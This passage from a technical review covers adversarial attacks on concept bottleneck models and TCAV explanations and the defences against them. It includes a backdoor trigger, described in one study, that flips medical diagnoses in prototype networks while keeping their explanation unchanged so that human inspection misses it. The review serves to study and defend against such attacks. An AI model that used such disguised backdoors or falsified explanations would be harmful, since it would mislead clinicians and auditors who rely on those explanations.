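| | Birds | 66 | 56 | 23 |
| | X-rays | 62 | 54 | 1 |
| Introduction: new concepts, as % of those first listed | Digits | 114 | 71 | 13 |
| | Birds | 33 | 30 | 23 |
| Confounding: similarity of the lists before and after | Digits | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
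| | Birds | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Confounding: average change in a feature | X-rays | 0.57 | 1.06 | 0.0019 |

The attack targeted one concept at a time and made a new altered image for each, so the erasure figures do not mean that one altered photograph loses two thirds of its concepts. When the attack introduced concepts into bird images, 92 to 97 per cent of the original concepts remained. If a model first lists 30 attributes, an introduction rate of 33 per cent adds about ten false ones. A digit has only two or three concepts, so a rate of 114 per cent adds two or three more. Many of these must be other digits' names, so the model may list "is a 3" for an image that it still classifies as a 7.

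The similarity measure for confounding is the Jaccard index, which is the number of concepts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 30 concepts that share ten have an index of 10/50, or 0.2, which is about the result for birds. Most of this change came from concepts that disappeared. In jointly trained bird models, 31 per cent of the original concepts remained after confounding, and the number of new concepts was only 13 per cent of the original number.

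For comparison, Sinha and colleagues ran an attack that ignored the concept scores. It erased at most 4 per cent of the targeted concepts, so erasure clearly depends on using the scores to steer the attack. Confounding depends less on steering, since even the unsteered attack reduced the similarity of the bird lists to 0.51.

It is unclear how visible the changes were, because the published settings can't all be right. Each pixel in the bird images could change by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 51 of 255 levels, more than six times what Brown and Kvinge allowed for concept images. But the erasure attack reportedly took at most 1,000 steps of 0.0001, which can't change a pixel by more than 0.1. Raising the limit from 0.2 to 0.4 should therefore have made no difference, yet it increased the success rate from 65 to 99 per cent.

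### Whether joint training is weaker

Sinha and colleagues conclude that joint training makes concepts easier to attack, arguing that jointly trained concepts are more likely to pick up spurious correlations with the class. The erasure results support the conclusion in all three collections, although the gap for birds (66 against 56 per cent) is not much larger than the variation between seeds. The 3-point difference for introduction on birds is well within that variation.

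The X-ray results for confounding contradict the claim. The average feature moved by 1.06 in the sequential models and 0.57 in the joint ones. The feature that moved least moved by 0.35 in the sequential models and 0.13 in the joint ones. These gaps are many times the variation between seeds, and Sinha and colleagues do not discuss them.

A hospital therefore can't assume that sequential training is safer. Which method is safer depends on whether the attacker wants to change one finding a lot or all ten at once. The grade in a jointly trained model may react more strongly to small changes in the features, which would limit how far an attacker could change the findings without also changing the grade, but nobody has tested this.

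### Training against the attack

Sinha and colleagues also propose a defence called robust concept learning, a form of adversarial training. It repeatedly alters each training image to make the model's concept predictions as wrong as possible, then trains the model to predict the correct concepts from the altered image. The first half of training updates only the concept stage, and the second half updates the whole model at a lower learning rate.

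The defence cut the success rate of erasure to 18 per cent for digits, 23 per cent for birds and 1 per cent for X-rays. It also withstood larger changes fairly well. When the limit on changes to bird images was raised to 0.5, erasure succeeded for 36 per cent of concepts in the defended model and 99 per cent in an undefended one. The result for introduction on birds is less certain, because the main results give 23 per cent and the appendix gives 7 per cent for the same setting.

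The defence made the bird model less accurate on unaltered photographs. Its error rate was 28 per cent for species and 18 per cent for concepts, compared with 21 and 11 per cent for a model trained on the same schedule without the altered images. The model therefore got about 20 of the 112 attributes wrong per photograph instead of 12, so the defence reduced false reports under attack but added them on unaltered photographs. On X-rays, the concept errors fell slightly and the grades became a little less accurate.

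The X-ray results are good enough to raise doubts. A feature might move by only 0.0019 under attack because the model is robust, or because its gradients are no longer useful for finding an effective attack. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) note in *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* that many defences remain vulnerable to attacks adapted to them. An attack that doesn't use gradients would help distinguish the two explanations, but Sinha and colleagues did not report one.

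### False about the image, true of the computation

Altering the image given to a CBM changes the classifier's computation, because the model computes the class from the altered concept scores. Tampering with the concept images for TCAV leaves that computation unchanged.

Suppose a simplified model computes an arthritis grade as 0.6 times the bone spur score plus 0.4 times the joint narrowing score. A knee with a spur score of 1 and a narrowing score of 3 gets a grade of 1.8. An attacker alters the X-ray so that the scores become 3 and 0. The grade is still 1.8, but the explanation now shows severe spurs and no narrowing, which is false about the knee even though the model did compute the grade from those scores.

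The attack also undermines users' corrections. A radiologist who notices that the spurs are mild and changes that score back to 1 gets a grade of 0.6. This correct change makes the grade less accurate because the false spur score had been offsetting the false narrowing score.

The report of severe spurs is wrong about whether the concept is present, but it is not a false positive interpretation by the definition used for TCAV. That definition requires that the classifier not use the concept, and this model does use its spur score. One could object that the score labelled "bone spurs" now responds to a pattern that no radiologist would call a spur, so spurs had nothing to do with the grade. The same dispute arises over the altered corgi photographs. The objection has force if readers take the explanation to mean "the spurs in this knee raised the grade", but much less if they take it to mean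 "the model's spur score raised the grade".

Erasure can also produce a false negative interpretation in the strict sense. If an attack lowers a score from 0.51 to 0.49, the concept disappears from the list, but the class stage still receives almost the same number and relies on it just as much. Sinha and colleagues count an erasure as successful if the score falls below 0.5, so their figures do not separate these cases from those where the score fell close to zero.

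### Changing the class and keeping the concepts

The reverse attack is also possible because a CBM predicts the class from concept scores that its list of concepts doesn't show. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (Opsahl and Antun, 2024) altered images so that a CBM predicted a different class while its list of concepts stayed the same. Suppose a model chooses between two classes by checking which of two concepts has the higher score. Changing the scores from 0.9 and 0.6 to 0.6 and 0.9 changes the predicted class, but the model lists both concepts as present either way.

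The method starts as an ordinary attack on the label. At each step it also checks whether any concept is close to switching between present and absent. If so, it finds the pixels whose changes push that concept towards switching and cancels or partly reverses those changes. The attack fails if any concept on the list changes.

| Images | Adapted attack succeeded (%) | Ordinary attack succeeded (%) |
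|---|---|---|
| Birds, 112 concepts | 57.4 | 16.2 |
| Artificial shapes, 10 classes and 5 concepts | 35.5 | 31.4 |
| Artificial shapes, 21 classes and 9 concepts | 26.6 | 22.5 |

Both columns count only cases in which the class changed and the list did not. The bird models, whose result looks the most impressive, had not learned the concepts properly. For about half of the photographs, they got 15 or more of the 112 attributes wrong, which Opsahl and Antun consider about as good as guessing. Lists with that many errors would be poor explanations even without an attack.

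The models for the artificial shapes did learn their concepts, such as large shapes, thick outlines and stripes. The attack still worked on a quarter to a third of those images, and the step that protects the concepts raised the success rate by only about 4 points. An attacker who just wants a wrong class will therefore often leave the list of concepts unchanged by accident.

Rounding every concept score to 0 or 1 before the class stage would rule out this attack, since identical lists would always give the same class. It would not prevent the attacks of Sinha and colleagues, which change the list itself. In a separate experiment by Opsahl and Antun, rounding substantially reduced the ordinary CBM's accuracy on birds. The hybrid models in the paper's title instead let information bypass the concepts. The attack was not tested on them, but their lists are unlikely to explain the class more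 completely than those of an ordinary CBM.

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, similarly disguised an attack on prototype networks, another type of model meant to explain itself. A prototype network classifies an image by comparing parts of it with learned patterns, and explains the result by showing similar patches from other images. Baniecki and Biecek retrained such networks so that adding a small patch, the trigger, to the corner of a medical image changed the diagnosis. In one version of the attack, they also trained the network to keep its explanation close to the original so that it would not reveal the trigger. In another, the explanation showed misleading evidence for the new diagnosis.

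In the version of the attack that preserves the explanation, the trigger changed 75 to 91 per cent of predictions, depending on the network and the task. In the most successful case, on skin lesions, accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 87.6 to 87.5 per cent. Unlike the attacks on CBMs, this one requires control over training.

Baniecki and Biecek suggest CBMs as the safer choice for secure applications, because a person can compare the named concepts with the image. They did not test this, and Opsahl and Antun's results are evidence against it. If an attack changes the class but leaves the list of concepts correct, comparing the list with the image won't reveal the attack. But Opsahl and Antun's attack must be computed separately for each image, so it doesn't show that a reusable trigger would work on a CBM.

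### What attacks on the label do to explanations

Most attacks on images are designed only to change the label, but the explanation usually changes too. Mikriukov and colleagues studied this in five ImageNet classifiers. They took 50 photographs from each of eight classes and used three standard methods to alter each photograph so that the classifier would predict each of the other seven classes in turn. This produced 42,000 altered images. They also made a smaller set by adding a visible patch.

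The researchers used a method that looks for recurring patterns in the activations, rather than defining concepts with example images as TCAV does. They interpreted these patterns by looking at the parts of the photographs that showed them. In photographs of fire engines altered to be classified as taxis, the pattern for the bottom of the cab fell from first to third in importance. The pattern for windscreens highlighted different areas, and one of the methods produced a new pattern that the researchers could not interpret.

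The change in these explanations does not by itself make them false, because the altered images also produced very different activations, especially in the later layers. In the last layers examined in two of the networks, the cosine similarity between the activations before and after the strongest attacks was about 0.2. An explanation that stayed the same would be more misleading, since the network was processing the image differently.

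Mikriukov and colleagues also broke the change in activations into a few directions. Moving the activations along one or two of these was often enough to change the predicted class. For attacks that ended in "taxi", the directions were similar whether the original photograph showed a vehicle, an animal or a piece of fruit. A label attack seems to work largely by pushing the activations towards features the network associates with the target class, including some that people would not recognise as part of it.

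TCAV could in principle help to detect this. Kim and colleagues ran a small test in 2017 on adversarial images that a network classified as zebras. In such a test, the concept images are unaltered, so the CAV for "striped" stays the same and only the gradient at the altered image can change the sensitivity. If stripes matter less than they do for real zebras, the result may be a correct sign that the network arrived at "zebra" in a different way, rather than a false negative. An unusual sensitivity is a reason to inspect the image, but it doesn't prove an attack.

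### Whether a bottleneck makes a classifier more robust

A bottleneck could protect the label by discarding details unrelated to the concepts. Bader Rasheed and colleagues reported in 2024 that CBMs resisted weak and moderate attacks better than ordinary classifiers. They tested whether the class stayed correct, whereas Sinha and colleagues kept the class fixed and changed the concepts, so the two results do not conflict.

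Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) made this point in *Interpretable but Fragile?* and compared the two kinds of classifier. They used an image generator that produces a list of concepts and then draws a picture from it. They could change an image by adding noise to the generator's starting numbers or by switching some of the concepts before it drew the picture. They gave the same pictures to an ordinary ResNet-50 and to a CBM built on the same network.

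For birds, the CBM changed its prediction slightly more often than the ordinary network in every test. Switching five of the 15 concepts, for example, changed the CBM's prediction for 80.1 per cent of the pictures and the ordinary network's for 77.7 per cent. Only this difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On an easier set of ten classes, noise almost never changed either classifier's predictions, and neither had a clear advantage when concepts were switched. When Zhang and colleagues used a deliberate attack instead of random changes, the CBM was more robust than the ordinary network to changes in the starting numbers but less robust to changes in the concepts.

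A classifier can be right to change its prediction in this experiment, since a generator that switches five of a bird's 15 attributes may well produce a picture of a different species. The noise tests are easier to interpret, but strong noise can also change what the picture shows. The study therefore supports the claim that bottlenecks offer no general protection more strongly than the claim that they do harm. It mostly measures how stable the predicted label is, so it does not show whether the concepts in an explanation remain correct.

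Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, attacks the label by way of the concept scores. If the class stage is linear, the smallest change to the scores that makes a rival class t overtake the predicted class y has the length

smallest change = (score of y − score of t) / ‖w_y − w_t‖

where w_y and w_t are the weights that the two classes give to the concepts. A lead of 2 points and a weight difference of length 4 give a smallest change of 0.5. Sridhar's defence, SPECTRA, rewards the model during training for making this change as large as possible.

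Sridhar tested SPECTRA on 15 bird species with 312 attributes. According to the paper's abstract, it raised the required change from 0.46 to more than 4,200 and reduced accuracy by at most 2.2 per cent. The detailed results do not support these two claims together. When the required change was about 4,250, accuracy fell to 61.6 per cent, from 72.2 per cent without the defence. Sridhar's recommended setting kept accuracy at 70.2 per cent but raised the required change only to 14.3.

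The figure of 4,250 also can't be the smallest change. Two lists of 312 scores between 0 and 1 are never more than √312, or about 17.7, apart. If the model assigns two photographs to different species, replacing the first photograph's scores with the second's changes its class, so the smallest change is at most 17.7. The figure of 4,250 may come from Sridhar's formula for several rival classes, which can return a much larger change than necessary.

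SPECTRA might even make attacks on the explanation easier. If the class changes only after a large change in the concept scores, an attacker can falsify more of the explanation before a change of class reveals the attack. Sridhar did not test this.

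## Tests on classifiers whose real behaviour is known

In most of the attack experiments, nobody measured how much the network relied on the concept, so it is uncertain which of two conflicting scores is false. Some researchers have therefore built classifiers whose dependence on a concept they control through the training images. A network gains nothing by using colour if colour has no relation to the label, but it will probably learn to look for a mark that appears on every training image of one class. The researchers then change only the concept in new images and compare the predictions to confirm what the network learned.

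When a classifier's real behaviour is known, a test can prove that an explanation is false, not just that it has changed. Nobody tampers with the images in these tests, so they also show how explanations go wrong in ordinary use. An analyst needs to know this before blaming an odd score on an attack.

### A network that ignores colour

In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) trained a small network to tell vertical bars from horizontal ones in noisy images. The bars were red or green, and colour was independent of orientation. The network classified every test image correctly. To check that it ignored colour, the researchers recoloured the bars, which changed the predicted probability by only 0.0011 on average.

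TCAV nevertheless found colour significant in two of the network's three layers, even after correcting for testing several layers and concepts. Colour appeared to have a positive influence in the first two layers and a negative one in the third. This is a false positive interpretation in the strict sense, and it occurred without an attacker.

The network had kept information about colour without using it. Linear probes separated red from green perfectly on held-out images at all three layers, so the CAV for colour described something that the layer really encoded. However, networks do not always keep information they don't use. In a second network, trained to recognise colour, probes for the bar's orientation scored only 59 in the first layer and 51 in the last, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

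The sign score can make leftover information about a concept look like influence on the classifier's output. In the two-dimensional example of stripes and dots, the gradient was (1, 0), so dots had a sensitivity of exactly 0. Sensitivities in trained networks are rarely exactly 0. If the gradient is (1, 0.001) and the CAV for colour is (0, 1), the sensitivity is 0.001 for every image. The sign score counts every positive sensitivity equally, whatever its size, so colour gets a score of 1, the same as orientation.

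Schrouff and colleagues found that irrelevant concepts typically scored near 0 or 1 instead of near the neutral 0.5, and that the score could flip between these extremes when they resampled the images and retrained the probe. A significance test does not remove this error if most runs fall on the same side of 0.5. The sizes of the sensitivities would have been a better guide, since they were smaller for colour than for orientation.

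The researchers found similar errors with photographs of objects pasted onto scenes. They balanced the 90,000 training images so that the object did not predict the scene, and trained one set of networks to recognise objects and another to recognise scenes. For each concept, they took its score in the network whose task depended on it and subtracted its highest score for any class in the other network. With a perfect sign score, the difference would be 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. But the highest of ten scores will usually exceed 0.5 by chance, so this measure exaggerates the error. The experiment with bars is better evidence because the researchers measured the effect of colour directly.

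### Measuring an effect instead of counting signs

As a remedy, Schrouff and colleagues propose integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS). It compares the image with a baseline, such as a black image, and takes into account how far apart the two are in the direction of the concept:

ICS = (distance from baseline to image along the CAV) × (average slope along the way)

The slope is that of the predicted probability in the direction of the CAV. Another possible baseline is the image's own activations, f(x), after a step back along the CAV to remove the concept. If a′ stands for these reduced activations and h for the rest of the network, the formula simplifies to the difference between two predictions:

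ICS = h(f(x)) − h(a′)

The score for a class is the average over its images. An influence of 0.001 over a distance of 2 adds 0.002 instead of a full vote. In the experiment with bars, colour scored close to 0, while orientation scored about 50 per cent for vertical bars and −50 per cent for horizontal ones. α-TCAV, by Schnoor and colleagues, uses smooth votes to address the same weakness.

ICS can produce false negatives, though. For the last layer of a network with two classes, and a baseline at which the network is undecided, Schrouff and colleagues derive

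ICS = cos²θ × (p − 0.5)

where θ is the angle between the CAV and the weights of the class, and p is the predicted probability. Suppose the network relies on a concept, but the probe finds its direction so poorly that cos θ is only 0.1. Even when the network is certain, the score is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, and the concept looks irrelevant.

Estimates are likely to be poor when there are few images relative to the number of activations. When the researchers cut the number of images per activation from 30 to 0.1 in the experiment with bars, the contrast between relevant and irrelevant concepts fell from 45 to 15 per cent. TCAV users typically have even fewer images per activation, with a few dozen images for thousands of activations. Randomly altering the concept images, for instance by flipping them or changing their contrast, made up for part of the loss in most layers of the larger networks.

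In an ordinary ImageNet classifier, the sign scores for perceived race and gender were 0.91 and 0.85 for the class "basketball", while the ICS scores were indistinguishable from those of random directions. Nobody knows how much this network depends on either concept, so we can't tell whether ICS corrected a false positive or missed a real bias. The probe for race was only 75 per cent accurate, and a poor probe lowers ICS. Schrouff and colleagues warn that the result does not prove the network is unbiased.

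### Networks trained to rely on a tag, stripes or blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, looked mainly for the opposite error. They trained classifiers to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise ten breeds of dog. They gave the training images of one class a spurious signal, a feature that predicts the label but has no real connection with the task. For example, they put a hospital's tag, "MGH", on the hand X-rays of children before puberty. The other signals were a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background.

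To check whether a network relied on the signal, they took images without it that the network assigned to some other class. They then added the signal and counted how many images moved to the signal's class:

spurious score = (images that move to the signal's class) / (images tested)

If 90 of 100 X-rays switch to "pre-puberty" when the tag is added, the score is 0.9. The researchers called a network spurious if its score was above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. A high score means that the signal is enough to decide the prediction, but the network may still use the bones when there is no tag.

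They used three measures to compare explanations:

| Measure | Explanations compared | What high similarity means |
|---|---|---|
| Known spurious signal detection | Spurious network on images with the signal, against an ideal explanation that credits only the signal | The method finds a signal that the user knows about |
| Cause for concern | Spurious and normal networks, on images without the signal | The method gives no warning of an unknown signal |
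| False alarm | Normal and spurious networks, on images with the signal | The method blames the signal even when the network ignores it |

For the hand X-rays, the TCAV concepts were the planted signals and parts of the hand that radiologists inspect, such as the finger joints and the wrist. The researchers trained 100 probes for each concept.

TCAV revealed the networks' reliance on the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them, but it did not reveal reliance on the blur even when the user tested for it. The blur result is the best evidence of a false negative interpretation without an attack, because the spurious score shows that the blur determined most of the tested predictions.

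TCAV gave no useful warning when the user did not test for the planted signal, because the scores for the other concepts looked much the same in spurious and normal networks. Those scores may be accurate, since a network that relies on a tag may still respond to finger joints. But a user who sees only plausible scores for joints and wrists is likely to conclude that the network is sound.

Adebayo and colleagues also examined a method that cuts images into pieces and proposes the pieces as concepts, so the user does not have to think of the signal. It isolated the tag in only 25 per cent of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

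### An unclear result on false alarms

The paper's text concludes that TCAV is less prone to false positives because normal networks showed no reliance on the planted signals, but its table of results for the tag appears to contradict this.

The table reports a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers could come from the same distribution. According to the text, a cross means the test found a difference between the concept rankings, and a tick means it did not. The false-alarm row contains a tick, so by the paper's definition of that measure, the test found no difference between the rankings from normal and spurious networks, which would be a sign of false alarms.

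The row for known signals has the same problem in reverse. Its cross should mean that the explanation differed from the ideal one, yet the text describes it as a success. Both rows would make sense if the researchers had run comparisons other than the ones they define. For example, they may have compared spurious with normal networks in the first row, and the tag's score in a normal network with a neutral score in the last. The appendix doesn't resolve this, because its section on the details of the measures is empty apart from the heading.

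Even under the favourable reading, a tick would be weak evidence, because a test on a few concepts can easily miss a difference. The table should therefore not count as support for the claim that TCAV raises few false alarms, which depends on the paper's text and plotted scores.

### Whether explanations changed people's decisions

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants knew that the classifier might rely on spurious signals. The table gives the median answers.

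| Explanation shown | Normal network, not warned | Normal network, warned | Spurious network, not warned | Spurious network, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the group given both a warning and TCAV scores leaned towards rejecting the spurious network. Without a warning, the median rating was 3 for each of the three kinds of explanation and 4 for no explanation. The paper marks these results as statistically significant, but a median of 3 suggests that people were undecided about the network rather than inclined to reject it.

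TCAV's advantage is also small. Warned users of TCAV gave the spurious network a median rating one point below the normal one, as did warned users of heatmaps. Warned participants with no explanation wrongly rated it one point above the normal one, so a one-point gap between medians is weak evidence that an explanation helped.

In the study by Schrouff and colleagues, 78 researchers and practitioners guessed whether a network would label an image as a zebra. Their accuracy was 69 per cent with no explanation, 65 per cent with concept scores for the whole class, and 82 per cent with both the class scores and ICS scores for each image. Many of the images were unusual cases, which may explain why the class scores alone did not help.

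### Why the two studies differ on false positives

Schrouff and colleagues found that TCAV assigns importance to a concept the network does not use, while Adebayo and colleagues report that it does not. Both findings can be right because the studies counted different things as errors. In the experiment with bars, colour was a false positive if its score differed reliably from the scores of random directions, and even a tiny but steady influence was enough to produce such a difference. The X-ray study compared whole concept rankings, so it could miss one misplaced concept among several correct ones.

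The networks probably matter too. The network for the bars has three layers and an easy two-class task, so its gradient may hardly vary between images. An unused concept would then have the same sign for nearly every image and a score near 0 or 1. The gradient of a network that sorts X-rays into five age groups is likely to vary more, which would mix the signs and keep an unused concept's score closer to 0.5. Neither paper tests this. Their results show that both kinds of error occur without an attacker, but not how often they would occur in other networks.

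### One classifier, two collections of images

Few image collections have concept labels, so users of concept-based explanations seldom have a choice of concept images. *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations* (2023) tests how much an explanation depends on the collection used, by explaining the same scene classifier with two labelled collections, ADE20k and Pascal.

Every method tested gave different results with the ADE20k and Pascal datasets. A simple method based on regression explained the class "hockey arena" by grandstands, goals, ice rinks and scoreboards with ADE20k, and by playthings and roads with Pascal. Network Dissection gave very different labels to 60 of 123 neurons. It labelled one neuron a detector of pool tables with ADE20k and of horses with Pascal.

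For TCAV, the researchers computed CAVs for 32 concepts from each collection. The probes scored 92 and 88 on average, where guessing would score 50. Yet the two CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.078 in the paper's text, or 0.087 in its table. If the vectors come from the classifier's last hidden layer, which has 512 activations, two random directions would usually have a similarity between −0.09 and 0.09, so the two CAVs for a concept such as "box" were on average hardly more alike than two random vectors, although each could recognise the concept.

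Many directions can separate the same images, so two different CAVs need not produce different TCAV scores. The collections also differ in content, with dogs in 12 per cent of the Pascal images and 0.5 per cent of the ADE20k images. Still, both explanations are of the same classifier, so an analyst who reports only one of them as a fact about the classifier is partly describing the image collection behind it.

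The paper also argues that if a network recognises bathrooms by first recognising toilets and bathtubs, those objects should be easier to learn than bathrooms. In separate tests, concepts such as these were harder to learn than scenes, with median scores of 7.6 per cent for concepts and 37.5 per cent for scenes on a measure of how reliably a model picks out the right images. The concepts may therefore only accompany the features that the classifier uses. This evidence is indirect, because a classifier could use signs of a bathtub that are too unreliable to identify bathtubs by themselves.

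The choice of non-concept images also matters. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to detect melanoma and tested clinical concepts that experts had labelled in pictures of skin. Probes for these concepts were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate when the non-concept images were random, and 60 to 75 per cent accurate when they were pictures in which the experts had marked the concept as absent. Probes for distracting features, such as a ruler in the picture, were 80 to 90 per cent accurate. TCAV computes a score even from a probe that is barely better than guessing, so the scores for the clinical concepts, which a doctor would care about, are the least reliable here.

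### Entangled concepts

Nicolson and colleagues studied concepts that occur together by generating images of simple shapes and controlling which colours, shapes and textures could be combined. One class was "striped triangles", so only stripes and triangles should count as evidence for it.

When every combination was equally common, TCAV gave high scores to only these two concepts. Nicolson and colleagues then trained a network on images in which only triangles could be red. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" became more alike, and "red" also received a high score. They regard that score as misleading. The network recognised the striped triangles in all 2,374 test images that contained them, so it evidently did not require the colour red.

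The network may still have used red as additional evidence. Everything red in these training images was a triangle, so the network could have learned to count red in favour of the class while still recognising triangles of other colours. A better test would be to show it a red striped square. If the network calls the square a striped triangle, the high score for "red" is at least partly correct.

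Concepts that exclude each other also become entangled. No shape in these images has two colours, and the CAV for "red" pointed partly away from those for "blue" and "green". A high score for "red" can therefore occur because red makes the classifier more likely to predict the class, because blue makes it less likely to, or both. In real photographs, it is harder to list which concepts occur together. Many of the images that the probes of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues wrongly recognised as buildings apparently contained sky.

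### Layers that contradict each other

TCAV examines one layer at a time, and its result can depend on the layer. For the class "solid red squares", Nicolson and colleagues found that the concept "cross" counted in favour of the class at one layer and against it at the next, although the probes were more than 93 per cent accurate at both. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, stripes seemed to count in favour of the classes "tiger" and "leopard" at a late layer but to have no influence at earlier ones.

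To measure how common this is, they counted the layers at which a concept scored above random CAVs:

consistency = |2 × (share of layers above the random score − 0.5)|

The result is 1 if all layers agree and 0 if they are evenly split. If three of four layers agree, it is 0.5.

| | Generated shapes | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Average consistency | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Pairs of concept and class at 0.5 or below (%) | 23 | 14 |
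| Pairs with an even split (%) | 5.5 | 2.1 |

Most pairs were fairly consistent across layers, but for about one in four with the generated shapes and one in seven with ImageNet, a user who examined a single layer had a considerable chance of getting the opposite sign to the one found in other layers. These figures are not a rate of false explanations, because both signs could be correct for their own layers if, as Nicolson and colleagues suspect, CAVs in different layers represent different components of a concept. In that case, only the general statement that "cross" helps or hurts the class would be wrong.

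More recently, *E-TCAV* (2026) reports that scores do agree across the layers of a network's final block when the CAVs are computed with a method called SignalCAV. But scores that agree can still be wrong. In the network that ignored colour, the scores for the first two layers both indicated that colour had a positive influence.

### Uncertain estimates and long lists of concepts

In *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023) trace many errors to methods that treat every concept score as equally certain. A concept's importance is uncertain when the concept rarely occurs in the images used for the explanation, when it is hard to recognise in them, or when the network does not encode it.

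U-ACE, a concept-based explanation method, was first tested by its developers in a case where the correct answer was known. They pasted a small letter, U or Z, onto photographs of cars and planes and trained three networks on them. U appeared only on cars in the first network's training photographs, equally often on cars and planes in the second's, and only on planes in the third's. U-ACE and other methods correctly showed that the importance of U for "car" fell from the first network to the third.

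As Piratla and colleagues added concepts unrelated to the task, such as animals, two existing methods ranked the relevant concepts lower and lower. They show mathematically why this happens with ordinary regression. Each irrelevant concept has some chance of scoring highly by accident. If that chance is 5 per cent, a single relevant concept stays on top with a probability of 0.95 to the power of the number of irrelevant ones, which is 60 per cent for ten and 8 per cent for fifty. U-ACE shrinks the weights of uncertain concepts towards zero, and it still ranked the relevant concepts highly with fifty irrelevant ones.

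The researchers also repeated the comparison of ADE20k and Pascal. They turned each method's scores into ranks between 0 and 1 and measured how far the ranks of important concepts moved between the two collections. The average shift was 0.41 for TCAV and 0.19 for U-ACE. If the two collections produced unrelated rankings, a concept at the top of one would move by about 0.5 on average, so TCAV preserved little of the order.

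However, the comparison is probably unfair to TCAV. The researchers examined the last layer before the class scores, where a single CAV gives a sign score of either 0 or 1. They ordered tied concepts alphabetically, so much of TCAV's ranking may have been alphabetical.

Like TCAV, a regression on people's own concept labels was unstable, changing by 0.41. This suggests that much of the difference comes from the collections. It also casts doubt on the study's use of that regression elsewhere as the standard of correctness.

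A method that can handle long lists of concepts could help find signals that users do not think to test. Piratla and colleagues ran U-ACE with 2,020 words as concepts on 40 ImageNet classes, each with a known incidental feature, such as doors for the class "doormat". The feature was among the ten highest-ranked concepts for 25 classes and among the top fifty for 36. The user would still have to pick it out of the list, and the researchers did not measure how many of the other entries were false alarms.

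### Newer benchmarks

In *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025) tested post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which use CAVs to add a list of concepts to a network that has already been trained. Their model used 112 attributes to classify birds by species. They measured an attribute's importance for a photograph by multiplying its concept score by its weight for the predicted species.

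The most important attribute was present in only 49 per cent of the photographs, or 55 per cent of those where the model named the right species. For an American redstart, which has a black throat, the most important attribute was "white throat". The region of the image that contributed most to the attribute's score was usually in the wrong place. When this region covered a twelfth of the image, it contained the centre of the correct body part 13 per cent of the time, compared with about 8 per cent for a randomly placed region of the same size.

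These figures compare the explanation with what people see in the photograph, not with what the model is known to use. An attribute can matter because it is absent. If "white throat" has a concept score of −2 and a weight of −1.5, it adds 3 to the species' score, so the lack of a white throat counts in favour of that species. The benchmark treats this as an error. More accurately, the explanation omits the fact that the attribute is absent, though this would still mislead a reader. When Aysel and colleagues ranked the attributes by concept score alone, the top one was present 84 per cent of the time, so the model often recognised attributes correctly and the problem came mostly from the weights.

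Other recent benchmarks try to control or infer the model's behaviour. *E-TCAV* uses photographs of celebrities in which some attributes rarely occur together. A network trained to classify hair colour may learn that a necktie is evidence against blonde hair, so "necktie" should get a low score for "blonde". This ground truth is only approximate, because the network may not have learned the pattern in its training data.

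*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) introduces 130 object-recognition models with 18 kinds of built-in reliance, for example on an object's colour, its background or a person's apparent gender. Some models are deliberately unnatural, such as a suit detector that responds more strongly when a woman wears the suit. Researchers can adjust the strength of each reliance to find out how weak it must be before an explanation misses it. The tests with tags and stripes could not show this, because they compared only networks with very high and very low spurious scores.

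The newer tests also have better safeguards against chance findings. If an analyst tests seven irrelevant concepts and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance of at least one false positive is 30 per cent, assuming the tests are independent. Rahman and colleagues correct for this across seven concepts in their audit of melanoma classifiers. They also include positive controls, which are cases where a working method should find an influence. Without them, a low score could mean either that the classifier does not use the concept or that the method cannot detect its influence.

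Signals that nobody suspects remain difficult to find. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, planted misleading features in several sets of training images and tried to discover them with Spectral Relevance Analysis, which groups heatmaps from many images to reveal the strategies a network uses. The method worked poorly when the features were complex and when very few training images broke the misleading pattern.

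## How to judge whether a concept explanation can be trusted

Analysts rarely know in advance how a classifier behaves, so they have to judge an explanation by indirect checks. Most proposed checks guard against chance or poor data, so an explanation can pass them even if someone has tampered with the concept images.

### Significance against random CAVs

The usual test compares a concept's scores with those of random CAVs. This guards against false positives caused by the chance selection of random photographs.

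A concept with very little influence can still pass the test, because more runs make smaller differences significant. Suppose a concept has an average sign score of 0.52, random CAVs average 0.50, and both groups of scores have a standard deviation of 0.1. With 30 runs in each group, Welch's t-test gives t = 0.8, and the concept fails. With 500 runs, the number Kim and colleagues typically use, t is 3.2, and the concept passes even Nicolson and colleagues' stricter threshold of p < 0.01. The classifier is the same in both cases, so an analyst should report the size of the difference as well as the p-value.

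A test that finds no significant influence is weak evidence that a concept doesn't matter. In the example with 30 runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is roughly −0.03 to 0.07, so a small influence is still possible. A poor probe can also hide a large influence. To claim that a concept is unimportant, an analyst needs a narrow interval around the neutral value and a positive control, such as another concept whose influence the same method does detect.

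The test cannot detect altered concept images, because every run uses the same ones.

### Testing many concepts

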